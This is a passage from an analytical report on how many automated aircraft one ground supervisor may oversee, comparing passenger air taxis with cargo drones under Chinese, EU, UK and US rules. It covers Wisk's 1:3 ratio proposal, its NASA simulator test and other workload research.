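| Freight, 2012 | $306 million | $20.35 million to $32.55 million for one fatal crash avoided |
| Freight, 2014 | $452 million | $3 million (base case) to $10 million (high case) |

On the 2012 figures, the rule applied to freight would have had to prevent between nine and fifteen fatal crashes to cover its cost. The passenger rule fell $14 million short of covering its cost in the base case, and the FAA relied on unquantified benefits to close that gap, but no plausible unquantified benefit would have closed the gap for freight.

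The Independent Pilots Association, the union of UPS's pilots, challenged the exemption in court. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, its lawyers said the exemption broke with more than seven decades of duty and rest rules that had not distinguished between cargo and passengers. The union also argued that the FAA couldn't consider cost at all, because Congress had told it to base the rule on the best available science. In *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge. The law also let the FAA consider any other matter it thought appropriate, and the judges found it reasonable to count cost among those matters.

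That judgment allows the FAA to treat freight differently but doesn't require it to. The judges also applied the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a similar dispute over supervision ratios might go differently.

Earlier bills in Congress to end the exemption failed. On 12 February 2026, four House members from both parties introduced the *Safe Skies Act of 2026*, which would extend the limits for passenger airlines to freight airlines. The Office of Rep. John Garamendi (2026), one of the four, calls the exemption a loophole that endangers everyone who relies on the shared airspace. According to the We Vote Project's summary of the bill, *Safe Skies Act of 2026*, the change would take effect within 30 days of enactment. The summary lists no action after the bill's referral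 to the House Subcommittee on Aviation on 13 February.

### The same sum for supervisors

A regulator could weigh the cost of a lower N in the same way. The FAA's value for an avoided freight crash depended on the number of crew on board. If the range covers crews of two to four, the FAA valued each life at about $6.1 million.

Moving from 1:20 to 1:3 takes 0.28 more supervisors per aircraft in flight. If a supervisor costs $100 an hour, which is only an illustrative figure, that adds about $28 per flight hour. The extra supervisors pay for themselves if

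crashes prevented per flight hour > $28 / (deaths per crash × $6.1 million)

On the river route described earlier, a crash kills an average of 4.1 people when the aircraft carries four passengers and 0.1 when it carries crates. To justify their cost, the extra supervisors would have to prevent about 1.1 crashes per million flight hours on passenger flights and about 46 on freight flights. Including the value of the aircraft, which these figures leave out, would narrow the gap.

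Even the passenger figure is hard to reach if the aircraft meets its certification limits. If it has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, together they would cause 0.1 crashes per million hours. Preventing all of them would recover less than a tenth of the supervisors' cost.

Accidents with other causes could reverse that result. In the records behind the FAA's certification limits, small single-engine aeroplanes had about 100 fatal accidents per million hours in poor visibility. At that rate, a 1:3 ratio would be worth paying for on passenger flights if it prevented just over 1% of crashes, but on cargo flights it would have to prevent nearly half. The reasoning behind Part 117 therefore supports a lower N for passengers only while the crash rate is high or unknown, as it will be in the first years of service.

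### Whether to start with freight

Some proposals to put fewer pilots in large aircraft have started with freight. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed an FAA funding bill that would have had the FAA, in consultation with NASA, set up a research programme on cargo aircraft flown by a single pilot with help from computers and remote pilots. Pilots' unions campaigned against the programme, and Congress left it out of the law it enacted that October.

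The main European proposal divided flights by phase. Airbus and others have promoted extended minimum-crew operations, in which one airliner pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. A study that EASA published in 2025 concluded that the evidence could not show this to be as safe as two pilots at the controls. The problems included a lone pilot falling ill, a resting pilot waking up too groggy to help, and pilots being unable to check each other. These problems would be the same on a freighter, and EASA didn't propose freight as a first step.

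Starting with freight would expose fewer people to risk while regulators learn whether the arrangement works. A ground-based operator could also gain experience with many cargo aircraft per supervisor, as long as the supervisors' tasks match those on passenger flights.

### The pilots' case for treating both the same

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, opposes smaller crews on both passenger and freight flights. In *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), ALPA argues that nothing on an airliner does more for safety than its pilots, whether the flight carries passengers or freight. It says pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and that teams of at least two pilots have kept about 50 million such events from becoming accidents.

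That figure doesn't show how many of the 50 million a lone pilot would have handled just as well. ALPA's earlier paper, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019), has better evidence. ALPA's members have jobs at stake, but this evidence comes from simulations by NASA and the FAA. When something went wrong, a lone pilot had a significantly higher workload than a pair, and pairs kept to the flight path better and used checklists more consistently.

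The Independent Pilots Association, the UPS pilots' union, makes a similar argument about fatigue. Its *One Level of Safety* says that cargo pilots use the same airspace and runways as passenger airlines and fly over the same communities, often at the hours when people are most tired. This argument would apply to an uncrewed freighter of several tonnes, but it is much weaker for a 5 kg parcel drone over farmland.

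Unions and developers of automated aircraft both think the payload shouldn't matter, but unions want fewer aircraft per supervisor and developers want more. If the payload doesn't matter, a freighter and an air taxi that create the same work for the supervisor should have the same ratio. A regulator could achieve that by allowing air taxis 1:20 or by holding freighters to 1:3. Arguing that passengers make no difference therefore doesn't justify more aircraft per supervisor, and may leave a developer with stricter limits on its cargo business.

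### What carries over to the ground

A second pilot adds a person who watches the same aircraft and can take over. Lowering N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, is a different kind of protection because it only divides one person's attention among fewer aircraft.

In the earlier model of a distracted supervisor, three people sharing 60 aircraft did about as well as supervisors who each had only three aircraft. The closest equivalent of a second pilot is therefore a colleague who watches the same aircraft, and an m:N team can provide one without extra staff.

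ALPA cites 39 cases in which airline pilots became incapacitated in flight between 1993 and 1998, and in each a second person could take over. If a supervisor working alone collapses, up to N aircraft have no one watching them. That is a good reason never to let a supervisor work alone, and it applies equally when all the aircraft carry freight.

In one NASA simulation, pilots in separate rooms who could talk only by microphone were confused about who was doing what far more often than pilots who sat together. ALPA cites this as an argument against remote assistance. The result also suggests that supervisors in an operations centre should sit within sight of the colleagues who might take over their aircraft, and of the hospitality staff who talk to passengers.

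The airline workload figures apply less directly to air taxis. ALPA says, citing FAA data, that only one flight in ten follows the plan originally entered in its computer. If air taxi flights lasted 20 minutes and 90% of them needed one change, a supervisor would have about eight changes an hour with three aircraft and 54 with 20. Airline flights are longer and meet more weather, so air taxis may need fewer changes, and software could make many of them. ALPA warns against assuming that what works for air taxis will work for airliners, and the reverse assumption needs the same caution.

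Some cockpit rules stop making sense when one person supervises many aircraft. Section 135.100 forbids crew from doing anything not needed for safety during critical phases of flight, which include take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. If each air taxi spent a quarter of its flight in a critical phase, a supervisor would have at least one aircraft in such a phase 58% of the time at 1:3 and more than 99% of the time at 1:20. Under a literal reading, a supervisor of 20 aircraft could almost never answer a passenger's routine question, so the operator would need hospitality staff to do it.

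Limits on working hours carry over to supervisors most easily, because a tired supervisor endangers every aircraft on the screen. But a regulator would struggle to copy the freight exemption. At a 1:3 ratio, one supervisor might have two freighters and an air taxi at the same time, so an operator would have to either keep separate groups of supervisors for passengers and freight or give all of them the passenger limits. Separate groups couldn't cover for each other when a storm hit one part of the fleet.

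## How regulators of uncrewed aircraft treat passengers and cargo

A regulator can be stricter about pilotless passenger flights by lowering N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, or by keeping N the same and making approvals for these flights harder to get. So far, regulators have mostly made approvals harder to get. China is the best example, because its regulators have already approved a pilotless passenger aircraft and two companies to fly it.

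### China's certified category

China's main rule on civil uncrewed aircraft, the Ministry of Transport's *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), known as CCAR-92, sorts operations by risk into three categories. Operators in the open category only have to follow general rules. Those in the specific category must also plan measures against the particular risks of the flight. Those in the certified category must meet every requirement and plan a complete set of measures.

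Under China's article 92.601, a flight that carries people is always in the certified category, regardless of the route's length or the population below. The same applies to flights with dangerous goods, international flights under instrument flight rules, and flights over densely populated areas by large uncrewed aircraft, which Chinese law defines as those above 150 kg. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) can add any other operation that it assesses as high-risk.

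A two-tonne freighter over a city is therefore in the same category as an air taxi. On a river route through open country, CAAC may put the freighter in the specific category, but an air taxi stays in the certified category. This fits the earlier estimate that passengers add far more to the average deaths per crash on a river route than over crowded streets.

CCAR-92 also treats passengers and cargo differently in several smaller ways:

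| Subject | Carrying people | Carrying cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft approved only for restricted use | Forbidden | Allowed, away from crowds and shared airspace |
| Break in service after which the operator must notify CAAC before restarting | 30 days | 180 days |
| Plans that a commercial operator must write | Service standards, a manual on lithium batteries and other dangerous goods, an accident response plan, and a plan to help victims' families | A cargo transport manual |
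| Minimum crew in the certified category | The number in the flight manual, plus more if the risks call for it | The same |

Only the last row bears on N. Article 92.685 bases the minimum crew on the particular aircraft's flight manual or operating limitations, and requires the operator to add people according to the risks of the operation. CAAC could use that wording to require more supervisors for passenger flights without changing the rule. But the article also covers certified-category freighters, and it doesn't specify a number of aircraft per person.

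Article 92.633 requires the supervisor to be able to take control at any time, and to override an aircraft flying automatically. This applies to every flight beyond the supervisor's sight, including parcel deliveries. A supervisor of twenty aircraft could override any one of them, but not two at once, and it is unclear from the article whether that meets the requirement. CAAC can't expect an override to always be possible, since another article requires aircraft in the certified category to follow a preset procedure along a predictable path when the command link fails.

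CCAR-92 has a provision on "distributed operation" but doesn't define the term. The State Council's regulation on uncrewed flight, which CCAR-92 helps to implement, describes it as people at several sites or terminals operating an aircraft together, each doing part of the work, with no single person having to be able to do everything. An m:N team might qualify, and so might a split between supervisors and hospitality staff. Someone must still be responsible for safety, because the penalties for drinking on duty extend to the person responsible for a distributed operation. CCAR-92 leaves the other details to the operations specifications, the conditions that CAAC attaches to each company's certificate. If CAAC has capped N for a passenger operator, the cap is probably there.

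CCAR-92 makes a captain responsible from the moment the aircraft first moves to take off until it has stopped and its main motors are off. After a landing on a golf course, for example, passengers would still be inside when this responsibility ends, so the operator would need to assign someone to get them out.

### The EH216-S and its remote crew

The number in a flight manual is set when that model is certified. CAAC had no airworthiness standards for pilotless passenger aircraft when EHang applied for a type certificate for the EH216-S, so it wrote standards for this aircraft alone. China presented them to ICAO, the United Nations aviation body, as *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). They cover an electric aircraft of less than 650 kg with at most two seats.

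To set the minimum remote crew, EHang had to consider the workload at each ground station. The special conditions list three parts of that workload: watching and controlling the aircraft's important systems, handling emergencies such as a failed link or a colleague who collapses, and making decisions as a crew. The list doesn't include looking after passengers. Regulators set the minimum crew of an airliner in a similar way.

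The special conditions also allow one ground station to control several passenger aircraft. The station must show clearly which aircraft the crew is controlling and warn of conflicting flight plans before take-off. The crew must be able to switch between aircraft without endangering any of them or interrupting the monitoring. These provisions set no maximum number of aircraft. CAAC has therefore accepted in principle that a crew may monitor more than one aircraft with people on board, with the number to depend on evidence about workload.

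Some requirements create work that wouldn't arise with cargo. The ground station needs a voice connection to the cabin and cameras showing the inside and outside of the aircraft. Either side can start a call, and the system must be able to answer automatically. Automatic answering makes sense when a supervisor has one aircraft, because a passenger in trouble gets through even if the supervisor is busy. But if the supervisor has twenty, a passenger's minor question could interrupt a diversion. The special conditions define the remote crew as anyone who takes part directly in the operation, so an operator could perhaps route these calls to hospitality staff, but it would have to persuade CAAC that they count as remote crew.

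The remote crew can also fly the EH216-S by hand, within limits that the software enforces, while Wisk's supervisor can't fly its aircraft by hand. A supervisor who is flying one aircraft by hand can't properly watch the others, so one person could supervise many aircraft only if manual flying were very rare or a colleague took over the others.

CAAC approved the design on 12 October 2023. The first version of the aircraft's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* requires at least two people to operate it remotely, plus observers as needed. This requirement, listed under the ground station, is the closest the Chinese documents come to a passenger supervision ratio, but it doesn't specify how many aircraft the two people may handle. If the station handles one aircraft, the ratio is 2:1, as in an airliner's cockpit. If it handled six, each person would have three aircraft, the same number as Wisk's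 proposed supervisor.

The minimum of two is also specific to this model, not a rule for all passenger flights. CCAR-92 provides for some uncrewed aircraft to need at least two people, whatever they carry, and requires those people to hold a qualification for the specific model.

Other limits on the data sheet probably do more to keep N low. The EH216-S may fly only by day, at most 120 metres above the ground, in airspace set aside for it, over sparsely populated areas, and within sight of the remote crew. A crew can keep only a few aircraft in sight at once, and a sightseeing site has little use for twenty. Operators would have reason to ask for a higher N only if CAAC relaxed these limits.

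### What EHang's certificates allow

A type certificate covers the aircraft, and a company also needs an operator certificate. On 28 March 2025, CAAC issued the first two operator certificates for pilotless aircraft carrying people, one to EHang's general aviation company in Guangdong and the other to Hey Airlines, a joint venture in Hefei. Xinhua's *China issues 1st batch of passenger drone operation certificates* (2025) reported that the holders could sell flights in approved areas, with tickets on sale at the operating sites.

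EHang notes in a published explanation that the certificates cover "human-carrying" flights but not "passenger transportation". By its account, transportation means regular flights on published or shared routes, with tickets sold to the general public. Human-carrying flights have no fixed schedule, can be cancelled for bad weather, and often use the operator's private routes. CCAR-92 lists the two as separate kinds of business, but both belong in the certified category because both carry people.

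At first, the certificates covered only flights that landed where they took off, so they did not allow an air taxi service. EHang said that it was preparing to apply for sightseeing flights between two places and would explore urban commuting gradually.

It isn't clear that CAAC has widened the certificates since then. In June 2026, EHang (2026) said that the EH216-S had completed more than 90,000 safe flights and called its services in Guangzhou and Hefei "routine commercial trial services". Yicai's *亿航智能：EH216-S完成首个载人eVTOL高海拔点对点飞行* (2026) reported that the aircraft had flown between two points at high altitude, but a single flight of this kind doesn't need a wider certificate for everyday service. In September, Yan's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) reported more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, which an EHang executive called a foundation for future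 commercial operations. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* described the company as working around an indefinite regulatory delay in China.

CAAC has some reason to be slow. Even if all 5,000 flights in Hefei went well, the rate of serious trouble could still be as high as one flight in about 1,700, by the rule used earlier for rare events. The flights also took place in easy conditions, over a park in daylight with the crew watching from below, so a regulator can learn little from them about how a supervisor would manage several aircraft over a city while seeing them only on a screen.

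Yan also mentions that 16 EH216-S aircraft flew in formation at a televised Spring Festival show in 2026, so EHang can evidently keep many of them in the air at once. But a rehearsed display is poor evidence about N for passenger flights, because its operators don't have to respond to passengers asking to get out.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Regulation 2019/947 has the same three categories as China's rule. Under article 6, a flight falls in the certified category if it transports people, passes over assemblies of people using an aircraft that needs certification to do so, or carries dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others in an accident. A national authority can also require certification if nothing less would control the risk.

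Freighters over cities are where the EU and China differ:

| Flight | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tonne freighter along a river | Specific or certified, depending on the assessment | Specific or certified, depending on the assessment |
| The same freighter over a city | Always certified | Specific or certified, depending on the assessment, and certified if it flies over crowds |
| The same aircraft with passengers, on either route | Always certified | Always certified |

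In the specific category, operators usually assess risk with SORA, which produces the SAIL levels described earlier. SORA covers the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft. It explicitly excludes carrying people on board, so operators can't use it to assess an air taxi.

A SORA assessment cannot by itself show that payload is irrelevant to the supervision ratio. A developer might use SORA to support a ratio of 1:10 for a freighter, then ask for the same ratio with passengers on the same route. The assessment would be valid evidence about third-party risk, which is the same on both flights, but it would not cover passenger illness, panic or evacuation, or how often a crash is acceptable when it kills everyone on board. The developer would need a separate case for those, and no standard method exists for deriving a supervision ratio from one.

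For flights in the certified category, Regulation 2019/947 refers operators to the EU's ordinary rules for air operations, which assume a crew on board. EASA has been working on rules that fit better, and has divided the work into three types of operation:

- uncrewed cargo flights under instrument flight rules between airports
- uncrewed flights in cities, with passengers or cargo
- flights in cities with a pilot on board

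EASA dealt with piloted air taxis first, and the EU adopted rules for them in 2024. EASA groups pilotless air taxis with uncrewed cargo aircraft that fly in cities, rather than with piloted air taxis. It seems to expect flying in cities without a pilot on board to cause more regulatory problems than carrying passengers. It could still set different supervision ratios for passengers and cargo. Rules for the whole group would be the natural place to set either a shared ratio or one with fewer aircraft per supervisor for passenger flights.

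The UK kept Regulation 2019/947 in its own law after leaving the EU, including the rule that transporting people requires the certified category. The government's *Future of Flight Action Plan* (2024) aims for piloted air taxis first and a demonstration of pilotless ones by 2030. Neither the regulation nor the plan sets a supervision ratio for passenger flights.

A country that wants a supervision ratio for passenger-carrying uncrewed aircraft has no international figure to copy. ICAO's relevant standards, in Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, cover international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. The concept of operations that ICAO's expert panel wrote for these flights left out carrying people.

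### The United States

The FAA has no three-way system like the EU's and China's. Its planned rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, mostly concerns drones that carry packages or sensors. The FAA's list of intended uses, quoted in AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), includes package delivery, agriculture, aerial surveying, training, recreation and flight testing, but not carrying passengers.

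The proposed Part 108 would exclude air taxis even if they carried only cargo. Its weight limit is 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), which would rule out even the small EH216-S, with its maximum weight of 620 kg. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a law firm's summary, adds that flights would have to stay below 400 feet unless the FAA authorised otherwise. The air taxis in NASA's simulation flew higher than that. The proposal therefore separates small aircraft from large ones, and in doing so excludes passengers.

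Within those limits, the proposal has its own stricter tier. According to Knobbe Martens, certificated operators could use larger aircraft and fleets and fly over people more freely, but they would need further safety procedures and a training programme. Companies delivering parcels under the simpler permit could have up to 100 active drones. That cap applies to the whole fleet, and the proposal doesn't seem to set a number of drones per person.

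The final rule may differ, though probably not on this point. The FAA sent it for White House review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that its substance was not yet public. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told a drone industry event that the published rule would be very close to what was already public. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026, according to Ryan. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the FAA added passenger flights at the last stage.

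American rules contain one general supervision ratio, and it applies to aircraft that can't carry anyone. Under section 107.35, a person may not act as remote pilot in command of more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, such as the one Wing holds. The default for a drone of a few kilograms is therefore 1:1, which is stricter than the ratio Wisk proposes for an aircraft carrying four passengers.

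The FAA has described pilotless air taxis only in outline. Its *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations* (2023) starts with pilots on board, some of whom may later move to the ground as automation improves, but it doesn't propose a supervision ratio for that later stage.

Until the FAA writes a dedicated rule, a company such as Wisk would need a type certificate and an ordinary air carrier certificate. Drone companies have followed a similar path, and seven held Part 135 certificates by the time of the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Passenger flights would be harder to fit under the existing rules, because the second-pilot rule and its autopilot exception are both written for aircraft with at least one pilot on board. The FAA would have to grant an exemption or change the rule.

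The FAA would probably set N in the conditions of that exemption, as it has for parcel drones. The first American ratio for passengers would therefore likely apply to only one company flying one model, and the FAA could raise it as the company's operating record grew, as it did for Wing. If the FAA started Wisk at 1:1 or 1:3, that might reflect a view about passengers or just caution about a new aircraft.

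### Stricter approvals without a lower number

All of these authorities treat passengers differently, but none seems to have published a general rule with a lower N for them.

| Authority | Does carrying people lead to stricter approval? | Does a general rule set a lower N for it? | Where a number could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, always the certified category | No | Flight manual and operations specifications |
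| EU | Yes, always the certified category | No | EASA's future rules for uncrewed city flights |
| UK | Yes, always the certified category | No | Conditions of individual approvals |
| US | Yes, in effect, because the proposed Part 108 isn't meant for passengers | No | Exemptions for individual companies |
| ICAO | Its concept leaves out carrying people | No | National regulators |

No regulator has yet had to decide on a high ratio for passengers in everyday city service, because the only certified aircraft has to fly within its crew's sight. The empty column therefore doesn't show that regulators consider passengers irrelevant to N. Where CAAC did set a minimum crew, it chose two people rather than one.

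The stricter approvals may still be the better tool. They deal mainly with the aircraft and the organisation, through design certification, training, command links and safety management. In the earlier model of a distracted supervisor, making serious events rarer mattered more than lowering N, so regulators that focus on certification are addressing the more important factor.

Regulators also have a practical reason to avoid setting one ratio for all aircraft, because some designs need more supervision than others. A legal limit of three aircraft per supervisor for all passenger flights would be too strict for a very good system and too lax for a poor one that needed constant attention. It would also remove developers' incentive to reduce the workload further once one person could supervise three aircraft.

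Setting N case by case has drawbacks, however. Companies can't plan around a number they learn only at the end of certification. The public may never see it, because operations specifications and flight manuals are harder to find than regulations. And an official who has already required the strictest certification because people are on board could also lower N for the same reason, without having to explain why the certification wasn't enough.

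Publishing the supervision ratio and the reason for it would help with all three. CAAC is in a good position to start because CCAR-92 requires operators to report their flights, operating hours and the number of people they carry, and to give details of their licensed remote crew once a year. From those reports, CAAC could publish how many flight hours each crew member supervises, and how that changes if it lets the EH216-S fly beyond the crew's sight.

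## What developers propose, and what simulator tests show

If regulators decide case by case how many aircraft one supervisor may oversee (N), the first limits for passenger flights will depend heavily on what developers request and the tests they offer in support. Wisk has made the most specific proposal of any air taxi developer.

### Why Wisk starts at three

Wisk's head of autonomy, Jon Lovegren, told Aviation Week that each supervisor would monitor three aircraft when service began, and later five, eight, ten or more. He attributed the low starting number to technology, procedures and regulation, such as the radio call to air traffic control for each take-off. Wisk hopes to reduce or eliminate these calls with the FAA's help.

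The earlier radio estimate partly fits this account. On 20-minute flights, radio calls for ten aircraft would take up 79% of a supervisor's time, above the 70% danger level, so Wisk can't reach ten aircraft without cutting those calls. But calls for three aircraft would take up only 24%, so the low starting number probably also allows for contingencies and reflects caution about a new system.

Lovegren gave no reason that concerned passengers. He also expects N to more than triple while each aircraft carries the same number of people, which suggests that Wisk doesn't see passengers as the limit. This is weak evidence because Wisk makes hospitality staff responsible for passengers, so it has already assumed that passengers add little to the supervisor's work. Wisk also wants to sell pilotless flights, so it has little reason to describe its customers as extra work for supervisors.

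Lovegren also said that on a normal flight the supervisors would "not be doing much at all". If a critical system fails, the aircraft starts landing by itself, because Wisk thinks that asking a relaxed person to take over suddenly would add risk. This makes a limit of three look oddly strict, but Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes managing the supervisor's workload as a particular challenge. Wisk's engineers first use software to model the sequence of tasks and predict the workload. They then put people in a simulator with several virtual aircraft and measure errors, reaction times, heart rate and eye movements. The results help them decide which alerts to show first and which routine tasks to automate.

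Both descriptions could be accurate if supervisors have little to do for most of a shift and far too much for a few minutes. N would then depend on the workload in those few minutes, and passengers would affect N only if they added to that workload, for example by calling the ground during a diversion.

### What each extra aircraft saves

Wisk considers a 1:3 supervisor ratio essential to making air taxis affordable, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*. To estimate roughly how much money is involved, suppose again that a supervisor costs $100 an hour. Suppose also that an air taxi flies for 20 minutes with four passengers, and a parcel drone flies for 11.5 minutes, the cruising time estimated earlier for Wing's longest deliveries.

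| Supervision ratio | Supervision cost per air taxi passenger | Supervision cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $8.33 | $19.17 |
| 1:3 | $2.78 | $6.39 |
| 1:10 | $0.83 | $1.92 |
| 1:32 | $0.26 | $0.60 |
| 1:100 | $0.08 | $0.19 |

A delivery company could hardly stay in business at 1:3 if supervision alone cost over $6 a parcel, but an air taxi company could, because four passengers share the cost. The air taxi company would also have two-thirds of the possible saving at 1:3, and moving to 1:10 would save less than $2 more per passenger. If the aircraft flew half empty, the costs and savings per passenger would double, but the pattern would stay the same.

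Parcel companies therefore have a much stronger reason than air taxi companies to push for high ratios. Some of the gap between 1:32 and 1:3 may reflect this difference in business models, so regulators shouldn't take Wisk's modest request as an admission that passengers need closer supervision.

### Pilots first, or freight first

The American companies Joby and Archer are designing air taxis with a pilot on board, so their ratio at launch will be one pilot to one aircraft. Aviation Week reported that they might later change the designs to permit autonomy, as regulations and public acceptance develop. Lovegren thinks that removing the pilot later would take a complete redesign and a new certification programme, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. Wisk's aircraft is one of the few electric air taxis expected to be autonomous at launch, according to FLYING.

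Starting with pilots on board could still help to settle the supervision ratio, because they could record how often passengers fall ill, unbuckle or ask to land. The earlier example of passenger calls used invented rates for these events. The pilots' records would be far better than guesses, though imperfect, since passengers might ask more of a pilot sitting in front of them than of a voice on a speaker, and might panic less with a pilot there.

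Other developers, such as the US company Reliable Robotics, are starting with freight. Reliable is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft widely used for cargo. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists cargo demand among NASA's reasons for studying remote supervision, along with operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. Supervisors of uncrewed Caravans flying under instrument flight rules would have to talk to controllers much as Wisk's supervisors do, so the ratio regulators allow for Caravans would be a useful benchmark for air taxis.

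The best comparison would be between freight and passenger versions of the same aircraft from one manufacturer. EHang has a logistics version of its EH216, and the Chinese company AutoFlight has developed both cargo and passenger aircraft. But crew numbers could differ for reasons other than carrying passengers. The passenger EH216-S requires two people on the ground. If the freight version needed only one, the reason might be that it flew over emptier land, or that its crew never had to fly it by hand. If a passenger version began service with a pilot on board, as Joby's will, there would be no ground ratio to compare. A company could avoid these complications by flying its passenger aircraft with cargo for a year, on the same routes and from the same ground station.

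### Four days in a simulator

On 15 July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested its 1:3 ratio with NASA. The test linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to Future Flight Central, a full-scale simulator of an airport's surroundings at NASA's nearby Ames Research Center. Brinkmann reported in Aerospace America that it lasted four days. NASA supplied the air traffic controllers and Wisk the supervisors.

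The simulated aircraft flew under instrument flight rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart. They shared the airspace with conventional traffic, and the controllers used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together and included contingencies. Annie Cheng, Wisk's lead programme manager for operations, told Brinkmann that an aircraft might have to abandon its approach and land elsewhere, and that a supervisor might face more than one emergency at once.

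Wisk and NASA recorded how quickly the supervisors replied to controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and how well the supervisors understood the situation. The supervisors also rated their workload on two standard scales. NASA's Task Load Index covers six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The Bedford scale gives a single rating from 1 to 10, based on questions such as whether the person could finish the task and how much capacity they had to spare. The Bedford scale is probably more useful here, because a supervisor needs spare capacity when a second aircraft gets into trouble.

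Wisk announced the test without publishing any of these measurements. It said that the test supported the feasibility of 1:3 and showed that supervised autonomous aircraft can "safely handle complex air traffic coordination scenarios". Without the measurements, outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisors could easily have handled a fourth aircraft or were barely coping with three. The number of simulated flights would also help, but Wisk declined to give it to Brinkmann.

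Even with a generous guess at the number of flights, the test gives little support for the word "safely." Suppose one supervisor handled three 20-minute flights at a time, back to back, for eight hours on each of the four days. If none of those 288 flights went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as one flight in 96, by the rule used earlier for rare events. Counting contingencies instead of flights helps a little, since the test could include many in a day. But if the supervisors had handled 50 without a mistake, their true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. In the earlier model of a distracted supervisor, someone who is free fails 1% of the time, and confirming that rate would take about 300 contingencies in a row without a failure.

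A test like this is better suited to showing whether the job is workable and which procedures cause trouble. Wisk plans to use the data to help standardise communication and reduce the workload of pilots and controllers. Cheng also described the more promotional aim of convincing the public and the industry that remote supervision is "doable without major changes in air traffic control". Wisk didn't say when the work might move from the simulator to real flights, according to AIN, although it's already testing two full-scale prototype aircraft.

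The accounts from Wisk, Brinkmann, AIN and AVweb don't mention simulated passengers, hospitality staff or any change of payload, and a light freighter could fly the same instrument route between the same two airports. As described, the test covered air traffic control and contingencies, so its results would apply equally well to an uncrewed freighter with the same automation. Wisk could reasonably cite them if a regulator allowed a 1:3 ratio for freighters but questioned whether air taxi supervisors could handle communication with air traffic controllers. The results aren't evidence that passengers make no difference, because nobody in the test had to deal with any.

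### Where the limit of four comes from

Brinkmann linked Wisk's announcement to NASA findings from January 2026 that monitoring more than four aircraft at a time could overwhelm one person. The research was more tentative than Brinkmann's account, but a firmly established limit of four would undermine Wisk's plan to reach ten.

Researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five small drones at once through simple departures, loops and arrivals at a mock vertiport, but each person on the ground monitored only one. They then simulated one person monitoring several aircraft and asked for comments on the display. Aerospace America described the work in January, after the researchers had presented it at an aerospace conference. The paper is probably *User-centered Design of Unmanned Aerial System Ground Control Station Interface for Multi-Vehicle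 Operations*, by Sun, Carmody and colleagues, which the Florida Institute of Technology lists among its papers from that conference.

The number ten came from static pictures of what the screen would look like with ten aircraft. The operators worried that so much information would seriously reduce their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the talk, said that more than four would be a problem.

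The evidence for a limit of four is mostly operators' opinions of a picture. It suggests that the display shown stops working somewhere between four and ten aircraft. Five might be fine, and a better display might allow ten. The earlier NASA simulation is better evidence that supervising many aircraft at once causes trouble. Pilots with twelve air taxis rated their workload close to the top of the scale, although they had to make all the radio calls themselves.

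In the January findings, operators also consistently said that they couldn't monitor several aircraft at once, and that automation would have to do the routine work so that they could deal with problems. If so, a supervisor with three aircraft waits for alerts and deals with one aircraft at a time, and N depends on how often a second alert arrives before the first problem is solved. Calls from passenger cabins would add to these alerts.

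The same NASA programme had begun with one aircraft per person. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the control software, using small real and simulated drones in place of air taxis. Six operators each completed 17 simulated flights, and seven operators flew real drones with trained observers in the field. They watched the aircraft steer around traffic and ordered automated emergency landings at sites the software chose from a list. They rated the software highly for usability and slightly lower for the quality of its information. Politowicz and colleagues warn that the ratings aren't meant to apply beyond these participants.

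Small drones are a sensible substitute for air taxis in research on screens and alerts, and their failures are much less serious. But they carry no passengers, so they can't reproduce conditions in the cabin. A research programme that relied on them could find a sound limit on N and still miss whatever effect passengers would have.

### A hundred drones at once

Research on parcel drones gives the strongest evidence that the number of aircraft each person supervises matters less than people assume. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing, had Wing's pilots supervise simulated deliveries on the company's usual display, across a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot had about 25 to 30 drones in the air in one session, and the target was 80 to 100 in the other.

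Each session lasted an hour. Between quiet periods, the pilots faced one approaching crewed aircraft, then two, and then bad weather that should have led them to pause operations. They wore heart monitors, eye trackers, microphones and armbands, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 counts as normal. Workload generally stayed in that range and didn't differ significantly between the sessions. The pilots had a good or very good grasp of the situation throughout. Adams and colleagues say the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

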